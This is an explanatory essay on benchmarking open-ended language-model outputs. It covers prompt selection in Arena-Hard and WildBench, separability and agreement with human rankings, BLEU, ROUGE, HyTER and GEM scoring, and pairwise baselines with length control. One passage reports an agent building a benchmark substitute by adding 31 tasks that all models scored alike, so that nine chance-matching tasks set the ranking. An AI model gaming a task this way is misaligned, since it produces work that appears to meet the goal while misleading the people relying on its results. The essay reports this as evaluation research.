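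Models can write thousands of prompts cheaply, but those prompts may favor the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and then translate all the texts into English. An independent program scored the translations. Each model ranked higher on its own texts than on the others', by an average of 0.09 to 0.24 places out of three. When the models also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. One likely reason is that each model's texts resembled one another even when their topics differed. The effect should be weaker in languages that models write more fluently, but the researchers also found self-preference when models wrote and judged open-ended prompts like those on Chatbot Arena.

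Some model-written questions are broken. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks rejected between 3.5% and 14.1% of each model's questions, for reasons such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. Models that were better at answering questions were only somewhat better at writing them (a correlation of 0.37). Newer systems do well when there is an answer to check. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. On each measure of quality, human reviewers passed more than 98% of the items they checked. But every item had a reference answer, so the result doesn't show how well a model would choose prompts that have none.

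### From AlpacaEval to the current benchmarks

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in *AlpacaFarm* by combining five existing test sets: 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They also had logs from a public demonstration of their own model, Alpaca. They withheld the logs to protect users' privacy but used them to guide how they combined the public sets, aiming to rank models in the same order as the logged prompts did.

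Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, classify only 6% of AlpacaEval's prompts as coding and 3% as mathematics, and note that more than 20 ask for recipes. Their benchmark, also called WildBench, draws on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They removed prompts that were very short, very long, toxic, not in English or too similar to another prompt, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest in roughly the same proportions as the original logs, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. To limit leakage, the researchers arranged with WildChat's maintainers to keep the chosen tasks out of the public dataset.

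Both sets date from an earlier generation of models, although some researchers were still using AlpacaEval in September 2025. More recent studies often combine Arena-Hard 2.0 with specialised benchmarks. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) pairs it with EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play such as mediating a conflict. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses three benchmarks for writing. WritingBench covers six fields from law to advertising, HelloBench comes from real user queries, and LongBench-Write requires texts of up to about 10,000 words.

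### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Li and colleagues built the original Arena-Hard in 2024 with an automatic pipeline:

1. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English.
2. An OpenAI model converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then sorted the embeddings into about 4,000 topics.
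3. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. More than 500 topics survived.
5. They picked 250 of those topics at random and took two prompts from each.

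Filtering all 200,000 prompts cost about $500. To check the labels, the researchers had three other models label 200 prompts and took the majority verdict, which GPT-4-Turbo matched 85.6% of the time. The score also predicts how well a prompt distinguishes between models, which is a better reason to trust the filter. When the researchers sampled 50 prompts at each score, GPT-4's lead over the weaker Llama 2 70B tended to grow as the score rose.

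The threshold in step 4 is strict, because a prompt can lack only one of the seven qualities. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), from the group that launched the Arena, gives labelled examples. "Hello" has none of the qualities and "what is cake" has one. A request for the opening of a short story about a man with an iPhone who travels back in time has three (specificity, creativity and real-world application). The filter would reject this request, no matter how hard it is to write a good opening. Most creative writing doesn't call for technical accuracy or much specialist knowledge, so it is unlikely to reach six points.

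Taking the same number of prompts from every topic doesn't correct this, since a field that splits into many topics still gets many prompts. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging made up more than 57% of Arena-Hard, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 new difficult queries, with the 250 creative writing prompts added as a separate part.

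### Separability and agreement with human rankings

One of the two main measures Li and colleagues use to judge a prompt set is separability, the share of model pairs that the benchmark can tell apart with confidence. To calculate it, they repeatedly draw a random sample of the judge's verdicts, allowing repeats, and recompute every model's score. The middle 95% of a model's scores form its confidence interval, and the benchmark separates two models if their intervals don't overlap. On the original Arena-Hard leaderboard, for example, it separated Claude 3 Opus (57.1 to 62.8) from Claude 3 Sonnet (44.7 to 49.0), but not Claude 3 Haiku (38.7 to 44.0) from Llama 3 70B (38.6 to 43.5).

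Agreement measures whether a benchmark puts models in the same order as people do. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) defines it using only the pairs of models that the human ranking separates with confidence. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates the models with confidence in the same order, −1 if it does so in the opposite order, and 0 if it doesn't separate them with confidence. The agreement score is the average over these pairs. For example, if the human ranking separates 100 pairs and the benchmark gives the same order for 85, the opposite order for 5 and no confident order for 10, agreement is (85 − 5) / 100 = 80%.

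The table compares three benchmarks on 20 models, with Chatbot Arena's English ranking from April 2024 as the human ranking.

| Benchmark | Separability | Agreement | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.78 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.64 |

Of the 190 pairs of models, Arena-Hard separated 166 and MT-Bench only 43. MT-Bench does much better on tau than on agreement because tau counts the order of the models even when their scores are too close to rank them reliably.

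High separability alone doesn't make a benchmark good. Scoring responses by length would separate most models very well, since some consistently write more than others.

### Open, closed and mixed prompts

No step in the Arena-Hard pipeline checks whether a prompt is open-ended. If anything, the pipeline favours prompts with definite answers, because a prompt gets the point for specificity by asking for a well-defined output. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists, close together, a request for C++ code that reads network packets and a request for instructions on how to approach ethical questions.

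A benchmark maker can screen for open-endedness by fixing the context and then trying to write two good responses that differ in content. The AlpacaEval prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" fails this test. If it stays in a pairwise benchmark, two competent models will both answer "Canberra" and the judge must either declare a tie or choose by style. The benchmark maker can also check whether a program could test the response directly, as it could for the C++ request by running the code.

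Screening thousands of prompts by hand is slow, but a model can do a first pass, as one did on real queries for Infinity-Chat. The model's labels need checking, since GPT-4o applied the label "open-ended" too broadly in the study by Malaviya and colleagues. Another way to screen prompts is to compare responses from several models. The responses may differ because some are wrong, or match because the models share a tendency, so this comparison is better for finding doubtful cases than for deciding whether a prompt is open-ended.

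Many real prompts include some requirements that can be checked. One WildBench user asked for an essay on the G20 summit with more than 1,200 words, plenty of factual data, some references to ancient Indian history and "beautiful and poetic" language. A program can count the words, and a grader can check the facts against sources and see whether the historical references are there. Whether the language is beautiful is a matter of judgement.

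It makes sense to check whatever can be checked and use a judge for the rest. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues) uses exact, numerical or symbolic matching where possible, and a judge with a rubric for the remaining 22% or so of responses. It uses one method per question, whereas the G20 essay needs several for a single response. Arena-Hard uses a judge for every response, and the judge first works out its own answer. Relying only on a judge is risky for technical prompts, since LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus, as a judge, sometimes overlooked small mistakes in code and mathematics that GPT-4-Turbo penalised heavily.

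Combining the parts into one score again requires deciding how much weight each part gets. A well-written essay of 1,100 words might be useless to a student with a strict minimum that it misses, but fine for a blog. Unless the prompt makes clear which requirements are essential, the benchmark should report the checkable and judged parts separately.

### Choosing prompts to match a known ranking

Li and colleagues treat agreement with Chatbot Arena as a sign of a good benchmark, and they defend their filter partly by showing that it increases this agreement. This is circular if the aim is to find out which models are better. A prompt set that ranked models more accurately than Arena visitors do would agree less with Arena, which would give its makers a reason to reject it.

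In one experiment, they applied the pipeline to WildChat and compared the 250 prompts it selected with 250 chosen at random. The filtered prompts had an agreement of 88.6% with Chatbot Arena, and the random ones 36.4%. But the random prompts still separated 75.6% of model pairs, which implies that they confidently reversed the Arena's order for roughly a fifth of all pairs. Perhaps many random prompts are so trivial or vague that the judge's verdicts mostly reflect style. Or perhaps people in WildChat want different things from Arena visitors, and different models serve them best. Agreement with the Arena can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the filter removed what a benchmark of ordinary use should measure.

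Similar prompts also produce similar rankings. Arena-Hard's agreement with votes on the Arena rose to 98.6% when the researchers counted only votes on the harder English prompts.

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when a benchmark's builder is free to select individual prompts because they reproduce an existing ranking, which Arena-Hard's makers at least didn't do. The researchers gave AI agents the scores of seven models on an expensive benchmark and asked each agent to write about 50 new tasks, with a scoring program, that would rank the models in the same order. The agents had up to 16 hours and could revise their tasks after seeing how well the rankings matched. The researchers hid three more models until the end, then collected new responses from all ten and counted how many pairs of models each set of tasks put in the right order.

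Five agents each built substitutes for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The first tests whether models can fix real software problems, and the second tests work on the command line. On pairs that included at least one hidden model, accuracy ranged from 14% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the 75%, on Terminal-Bench. Across all ten task sets, the agents' substitutes got 117 of 230 pairs right, or 51%. Even on pairs of models that the agents had worked with, accuracy on new responses was only 56%.

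DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempt at SWE-bench shows how a task set can match a ranking without measuring much. The agent noticed that all seven models got full marks on many of its tasks. It picked nine tasks whose scores happened to follow the known ranking, but the rules required at least 40, so it added 31 on which all seven models scored the same. This left the nine to determine the set's ranking. The 40-task set ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly, as did the final set of 50. With new responses, the final set's accuracy fell to 55%, and on pairs that included a hidden model it was 32%. With only seven models to rank, a large pool of tasks will contain some that match the ranking by luck.

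These results don't transfer directly to open-ended benchmarks. The reference rankings came from tasks with checkable results, not human votes, and short tasks may be a poor substitute for hours of software work however carefully an agent selects them. Each agent also had only one run per benchmark, with three hidden models. Still, if fitting a benchmark to a known ranking can fail this badly when the ranking is based on ground truth, a good fit to human votes is weak evidence for a benchmark unless it also works on models its makers didn't use.

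The natural reply is that, without an answer key, agreement with human preferences is the only outside check on a benchmark. LMSYS argues more modestly that developers use benchmarks to choose between models, and that a benchmark's purpose is to predict cheaply how a large, expensive human evaluation would rank them.

LMSYS tested the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a predicted probability and what happened. Giving the wrong model a 90% chance of winning brings a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a 60% chance. Arena-Hard's average was 0.07, slightly better than the 0.08 for a random sample of 20,000 human votes. That is impressive for a test that costs about $25 per model, although the score worsened to 0.17 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

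I think the reply justifies checking against people's judgments, but not relying on Chatbot Arena alone. A company choosing a model for its customers could collect a few hundred votes from them and might get a different ranking. The Arena is also an imperfect outside check because developers train on its data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it. Training on that data can raise a model's score on both the Arena and Arena-Hard, so the two rankings could agree even if the model hasn't become more useful to people outside the Arena.

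Benchmark developers can make the check harder to pass by finalizing their prompts first and then comparing the rankings on models released later, because they could not have chosen the prompts to suit models that didn't exist yet.

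## Comparing a response with human-written reference answers

Long before language models could act as judges, researchers in translation and summarisation scored responses against reference answers written by people. A program counted how many words and phrases a response shared with a reference answer, and more overlap meant a higher score. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it assumes that a better response looks more like the reference.

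### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU for machine translation in 2002, and Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE for summaries in 2004. Both are still in use.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, a program works out p(n), the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, so writing "time" eight times gains nothing. The score is

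BLEU = b × (p(1) × p(2) × p(3) × p(4))^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for short responses. It equals 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if the reference has r words and the response has only c.

ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE family of scores, is based on the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both the response and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. The score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

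Suppose the reference is "Time is a river that carries everything away".

| Response | Words shared | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a spoon that carries everything away | 7 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Time is a river | 4 of 4 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Hours are thieves that never return what they take | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0.12 |

For the spoon response, the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2. This response gets the highest score by both methods, even though spoons don't carry anything away. The thieves response is a good metaphor, but it shares only the word "that" with the reference, so it scores zero on BLEU and almost zero on ROUGE-L.

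Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to use several references per sentence because good translators choose different words. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the references, while ROUGE scores the response against each reference and takes either the best score or the average. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, so the score depends less on whether any one sentence happens to be worded like its references.

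Adding a second reference, "Hours are thieves that never give back what they steal", would raise the score of the third response, because seven of that response's nine words appear in it. It would not raise the score of "Each year tears a page out of me". Extra references help when a response rewords an idea that somebody has already thought of, but not when the idea itself is new.

### Billions of references for one sentence

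Adding more references should be easiest for translation, since the original sentence fixes the meaning and only the wording varies. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) argued in *HyTER* that BLEU and similar scores used sound formulas but too few references. If a benchmark held every correct translation of a sentence, a program could find the one closest to a system's output and count the edits between them, which would be zero for any correct output.

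One web tool lets a person write enormous numbers of translations at once. The annotator begins with short phrases and saves the alternatives for each one on a card. For a Spanish phrase about the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi, for example, one card holds alternatives such as "prime minister", "PM" and "premier", and another holds his full name and his surname. Larger cards combine the smaller ones, as in "the [prime minister] of Italy". Five ways of writing "prime minister", two ways of adding Italy, two versions of the name and three ways of joining name and title make 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 versions of the phrase. The tool stores the result as a network of branching paths, and each path through it is one translation.

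Annotators built networks of English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. The median network by one annotator held 1.5 million translations of an Arabic sentence or 5.2 million of a Chinese one. When Dreyer and Marcu pooled all the annotators' networks, the medians rose to 21 billion for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese. They rose to 210 billion and 850 billion when phrases from different annotators could also be combined. Some of these translations are clumsy. Three English speakers checked the 1,836 translations closest to real human and machine translations, and 90% were accepted as grammatical by at least one speaker.

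The score, also called HyTER, is the number of edits to the closest path divided by that path's length. It distinguished human translations from machine translations better than the older scores. On a scale where 0 is perfect, machine translations averaged about 1.9 times the score of human ones, compared with 1.4 times for BLEU with three references. Human raters saw a wider gap, roughly ten to one. HyTER also ranked five Chinese–English systems in the same order as the human evaluations, which BLEU did not.

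The benefit was less clear on single sentences. Dreyer and Marcu compared each score with the number of edits experienced annotators needed to correct a translation. Going from one reference to four raised BLEU's correlation with this measure from 0.51 to 0.68 for Arabic and from 0.46 to 0.61 for Chinese. With billions of references, HyTER reached 0.71 for Chinese but only 0.64 for Arabic, slightly below BLEU with four. For documents of 64 sentences, the choice of score hardly mattered because every score had a correlation of at least 0.95.

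The networks were also incomplete. Turning an independent human translation into the closest path in the network took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, though about half of these edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that". Dreyer and Marcu estimate that a good network takes two or three annotators 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, or about 800 to 1,500 hours for 204 sentences. If that much work can't capture every way of expressing one fixed meaning, it is very unlikely to capture every good answer to a prompt whose good answers differ in meaning.

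### When the meaning isn't fixed

In conversation, a reply can make sense and still have no words in common with the reference answer. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to the cinema. The recorded reply, used as the reference, turns this down and proposes something active, while a model's reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing.

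To see how much this matters, the researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. For each conversation they gathered five replies: one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, three from different dialogue models and one written by a person. Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how reasonable it was, and the researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. They then compared the ratings with several automatic scores, each of which used the reply in the original conversation as its only reference. METEOR is an overlap score that also accepts synonyms. The embedding average takes the mean of the word embeddings in each reply and measures how similar the means are.

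The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the replies in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to two-word sequences) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU (up to four-word sequences) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

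None of the automatic scores correlated significantly with the volunteers' ratings on Ubuntu. The best correlation on Twitter was 0.36, but it fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the". The volunteers agreed almost perfectly with one another, so the weak correlations can't be explained by people being unable to tell good replies from bad ones. The task also wasn't very demanding, because one reply in five was random.

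The embedding scores still separated some dialogue models from others with high statistical confidence, so anyone who looked only at that result would have concluded that the scores worked.

Forty conversations are a small sample, and the study does not settle whether several references per conversation would have helped. Liu and colleagues doubted that they would, because replies vary so much that word-overlap metrics would need too many references to find a match. They mention a variant of BLEU that uses several references with human quality ratings. On Twitter conversations, its correlation with human judgement was weak to moderate.

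### What replaced word overlap

After these two studies, researchers moved on to scores that compare meaning, such as BERTScore, which matches words using embeddings that depend on their context, and BLEURT, a small language model trained on human ratings. Judges then replaced these scores almost entirely for chat models. Summarisation has changed more slowly. *References Matter* surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. When those papers used a judge, it worked without a reference about two thirds of the time.

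*References Matter* (2025) is the best recent test of how much the choice of reference affects scores. It uses three collections of texts that each come with several human summaries. When the researchers scored human summaries against the others of the same text, ROUGE-L averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100, even though all of them were meant to be model answers. On a set of 100 news articles with 11 summaries each, the ROUGE-1 (single-word) scores of human summaries of the same article typically differed by about 35 points, while those of all the tested systems' outputs differed by less than 20.

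With differences that large, the choice of reference can change which system scores highest. The researchers drew references at random 100 times and ranked the systems each time. With one reference per text, rankings by BLEU and ROUGE often agreed only weakly from one draw to the next, except on a set of very short summaries. On the news articles, the version of ROUGE that uses only the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one.

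Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, however. Adding references brought the automatic scores closer to human ratings for summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019. For four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, it made no difference or slightly reduced the already weak correlation. The two groups summarised different texts, so the models may not fully explain the difference, but earlier research had also found that these scores correlate less with human ratings as the outputs improve.

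*BLEUBERI* (2025), however, reports that BLEU, given high-quality references, agreed with human preferences on general instructions about as well as strong reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses. The researchers also trained three language models using BLEU as the reward. These models were competitive on four benchmarks with models trained on a reward model's scores, and human evaluators found their responses similarly good.

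This is surprising after the results on dialogue, but training and testing place different demands on a score. A model that learns to write more like one good answer will usually improve, even if there are many other good answers, whereas a benchmark has to score those other answers fairly too. It also helps that many everyday instructions, such as a request to explain antibiotics, leave less freedom in how to respond than small talk does.

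### Treating references as samples

The problem with the spoon and the thieves comes from treating one metaphor as the standard. An evaluator can instead treat a reference as a sample, one competent person's answer to the same task, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. Similarity to the reference can still be evidence that a response is good, but it is no longer the goal.

#### How much one review reveals about another

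Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, apply this idea to peer review, where experts assess a scientific paper. Two good reviews of a paper can differ a great deal, but if both reviewers read it carefully, each review should make the other easier to predict. Their method, GEM, measures by how much. If x is the response and y is the reference, then

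score = log P(y given x) − log P(y)

A language model supplies both probabilities. It estimates how likely each word or word fragment in the reference is, given the text before it, and multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole reference. The program does this once with the response in the prompt and once without it. Suppose the reference contains the criticism that a study had too few patients, and the model gives this criticism a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the response. If the response also criticises the sample size, the probability might rise to 8 in 1,000, for a score of log 8, or about 2.1. If the response only praises the writing, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 and the score is zero. (Probabilities of whole reviews are far smaller, but the score depends only on the ratio.) Averaged over many papers, the score estimates mutual information, which is how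 much one variable reveals about another.

The reference doesn't have to be excellent, because garbling a message can't increase the information it carries about anything else (the data processing inequality). If one reviewer's comments are just a noisier version of another's, they can't carry more information about a third person's review, even if the third person is a mediocre reviewer. The better reviewer should therefore score at least as high on average, apart from errors in the language model's estimates. This guarantee applies only when one set of responses is a degraded version of the other, so it doesn't cover two reviewers who notice different problems.

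One review can also help predict another for uninteresting reasons, such as a shared style or topic. To reduce this effect, GPT-4o first summarises both texts in a uniform style. A variant called GEM-S also includes the paper's abstract in the prompt for both probabilities, so that repeating what is obvious from the abstract doesn't raise a response's score.

The researchers compared GEM with other scores in two ways. The table's first column of numbers gives each score's rank correlation with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The other columns show how the average score changed, in standard deviations, when the researchers tampered with reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Deleting every other sentence, or replacing the review with one that a model wrote from the abstract alone, should lower the score, and adding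 meaningless sentences shouldn't raise it.

| Score | Correlation with grades | Sentences deleted | Written from abstract | Meaningless padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | −0.28 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.54 | −1.29 | +0.72 | +0.11 |
| GEM | 0.43 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o's scores were closest to the instructor's grades and fell the most when sentences were missing. But it scored reviews by a model that hadn't been given the paper much higher than real ones, perhaps because they were fluent and covered everything a review usually covers. GEM and GEM-S gave lower scores both to these reviews and to those with missing sentences. Padding also raised GPT-4o's scores slightly.

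GEM needs references that contain original human information, as Xu and colleagues point out, and better language models won't remove that need. If every reference came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might get the best score simply for predicting its own output. The method also gives no credit for a valid criticism that nobody else thought of, unless it makes the other reviews more predictable. This matters less in peer review, where several people look at one paper with the same flaws, than in creative writing, where a line like "Hours are thieves" is almost no help in predicting what another writer will say about time.

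#### A thousand answers per question

A single sample answer shows little of the range of good answers, so Imajo, Hirano and colleagues collected a thousand answers to each of 50 questions for *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025). The questions, such as "What is renewable energy?", are in Japanese and follow the national school curriculum. Each answer should be about 100 characters long, equivalent to 40 to 50 words in English.

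People wrote one sample answer per question, but writing thousands would have cost too much. The researchers had three large Japanese models generate millions of answers per question, using sample answers to other questions as a guide to style and length. They then used handwritten rules to remove incorrect answers. For example, an answer about how often the hands of a clock overlap in a day had to include the number 22. They also removed any answer with a five-character sequence that no other answer contained, since rare sequences often come from invented details. Of the remaining answers, they kept the 30,000 closest to 100 characters and chose 1,000 that together had nearly the same mix of phrases as the full 30,000.

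A tested model's score is the average of three parts:

- Fluency measures how common the response's character sequences, from one to ten characters long, are in the reference set.
- Truthfulness is roughly the share of its three-character sequences that have a frequency of at least 0.5% in the reference set.
- Helpfulness is the share of required terms it includes. An answer about superconductivity must mention temperature, resistance, zero and magnetism.

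Across 50 models, the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings by GPT-4o. The two measures weren't fully independent, however, because GPT-4o was given the human sample answer when it graded, and those sample answers had also shaped the style and length of the reference set. Correlations with two established Japanese benchmarks were lower, though still above 0.7. Basing the reference set on only one of the three models barely changed the results. Scoring a response takes almost no computing power.

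Some of the labels are misleading. "Truthfulness" measures whether a phrase is common, so a widespread misconception would pass unless one of the handwritten rules caught it. Most of the questions also aren't open-ended in content, because their good answers make similar points. Any good short answer about renewable energy, for example, will mention sun, wind and water. Imajo and colleagues suggest that the method works because few phrases are acceptable in short answers to specific questions. They have not tested it on tasks such as generating ideas or holding a conversation.

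### Is a human answer the ceiling?

A response gets the highest possible score on any overlap metric by copying the reference. This does little harm while models write worse than people, because responses closer to the reference are usually better. Once a model can write something better than the reference, its improvements on the reference lower its score.

In some fields, human-written answers are probably not ideal references. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, includes human-written responses along with weighted criteria that physicians wrote for grading each response. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the human-written responses as reference material for generating new criteria. They found that these responses do not score highly under HealthBench's own expert criteria, so they treated them as examples rather than ideal answers.

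An appendix reports that the human responses fall short of the criteria but gives no score, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. The responses may leave out things that a patient should know, or the criteria may reward thoroughness that a busy doctor would reasonably skip. Either way, the benchmark contains two conflicting expert opinions about what a good response looks like, so a model that scored well by resembling the human responses could score badly on the criteria.

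*References Matter* provides more precise evidence from summarisation. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who had written them. Each document had five human summaries and four by language models. The models wrote 44% of the summaries but received about 56% of the votes for the best one. The margins were small, and GPT-4o scored below the human average for coherence and relevance. But the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and one was small enough to run on a laptop. If human summaries were already no better than the models' on average, a summary's distance from them couldn't indicate much about its quality, which may be why adding more human references didn't help.

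Human answers scored highest in the Japanese benchmark, with 1.05 against 0.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the major models. But the researchers wrote both the human answers and the lists of required terms, so the answers predictably contained every term. In peer review, the result depends on what counts as informative. Several large models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract. When Xu and colleagues also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that a paper's own authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. They suspect that people, unlike models, don't bother to repeat what the authors have already admitted.

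A human answer can still be useful if a judge or rater compares the response with it directly and picks the better one, instead of scoring how similar they are. A model that writes something better than the reference can then win the comparison, rather than lose points for being different.

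## Comparing a response with another model's output

Most benchmarks that directly compare responses store answers from another model rather than from a person. Model answers cost almost nothing to produce, and they can be generated for every prompt in the same style.

### How the comparison works

AlpacaEval's procedure is typical:

1. The benchmark's makers run the baseline model once on all 805 prompts and save its responses.
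2. A developer runs a new model on the same prompts.
3. For each prompt, a program shows the judge both responses in random order, without the models' names.
4. The judge picks the better response. The program records how probable each choice was, so a close call might count as 0.55 of a win.
5. The program averages these values into a win rate. If the two responses are identical, each gets half.

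AlpacaEval costs less than $10 per model and takes under three minutes, according to its documentation. Arena-Hard works much like AlpacaEval, but its judge sees each pair in both orders and chooses among five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. A clear win counts as three ordinary wins, as Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores*.

The stored response is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be correct, so a win rate means little until we know which model is the baseline.

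### When the baseline changes

AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, so even a much better model could score less than five points higher. In January 2024, AlpacaEval switched its baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder, and GPT-4's win rate dropped to 23.6%, although the model was no worse than before. AlpacaEval replaced the judge and its instructions at the same time, so the new baseline may not explain the whole drop.

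| Benchmark | Baseline |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 2023 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval, since January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard, original | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, difficult queries | o3-mini |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| WildBench | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B |

Arena-Hard 2.0 uses a different baseline for each part, so a model's scores on different parts can't be compared directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that GPT-4.1 mini scored 51.3 on difficult queries and 50.0 on creative writing. These scores mean that it is about as good as o3-mini at difficult queries and about as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing.

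WildBench compares each model with three baselines of different strengths and averages the results. A positive score means that the tested model did better than the baseline overall. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, list the separate scores of 21 models, including these two:

| Tested model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Average |
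|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | −18.43 | 30.06 | 45.80 | 19.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −11.28 | 27.15 | 40.09 | 18.65 |

Gemini is seven points ahead of Llama 3 when GPT-4 Turbo is the only baseline, but almost six points behind when the only baseline is Llama 2. Llama 3 is narrowly ahead when the scores are averaged across baselines, although voters on Chatbot Arena preferred Gemini.

#### A human baseline

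When the baseline is human work, a score of 50% keeps its meaning as new models come out. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, consists of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals complete each task, and other professionals in the same occupation compare the result with a model's without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons on the 220 public tasks. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

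These figures count a tie as a full success, so they aren't win rates in the usual sense. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses would score 60%, even though it is level with the professionals. A human baseline is also expensive, and it stops distinguishing between models once they all win nearly every comparison.

### Controlling for length

A model can raise its win rate by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, it beat its own standard responses 64.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

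Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models had written responses of the same length. They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(tested model preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model + length + prompt)))

The model term measures how much better the tested model generally is than the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer its response is, and it levels off, so going from 1,000 words to 2,000 matters less than going from 100 to 1,100. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero, recalculates every probability and averages them.

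Suppose on one prompt the model term is 0.1, the length term 0.5 and the prompt term 0. The regression predicts a 65% chance that the judge prefers the tested model. Without the length term, the chance falls to 52%, so most of the apparent advantage came from length.

| Model and score | Asked to be concise | Standard | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
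| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

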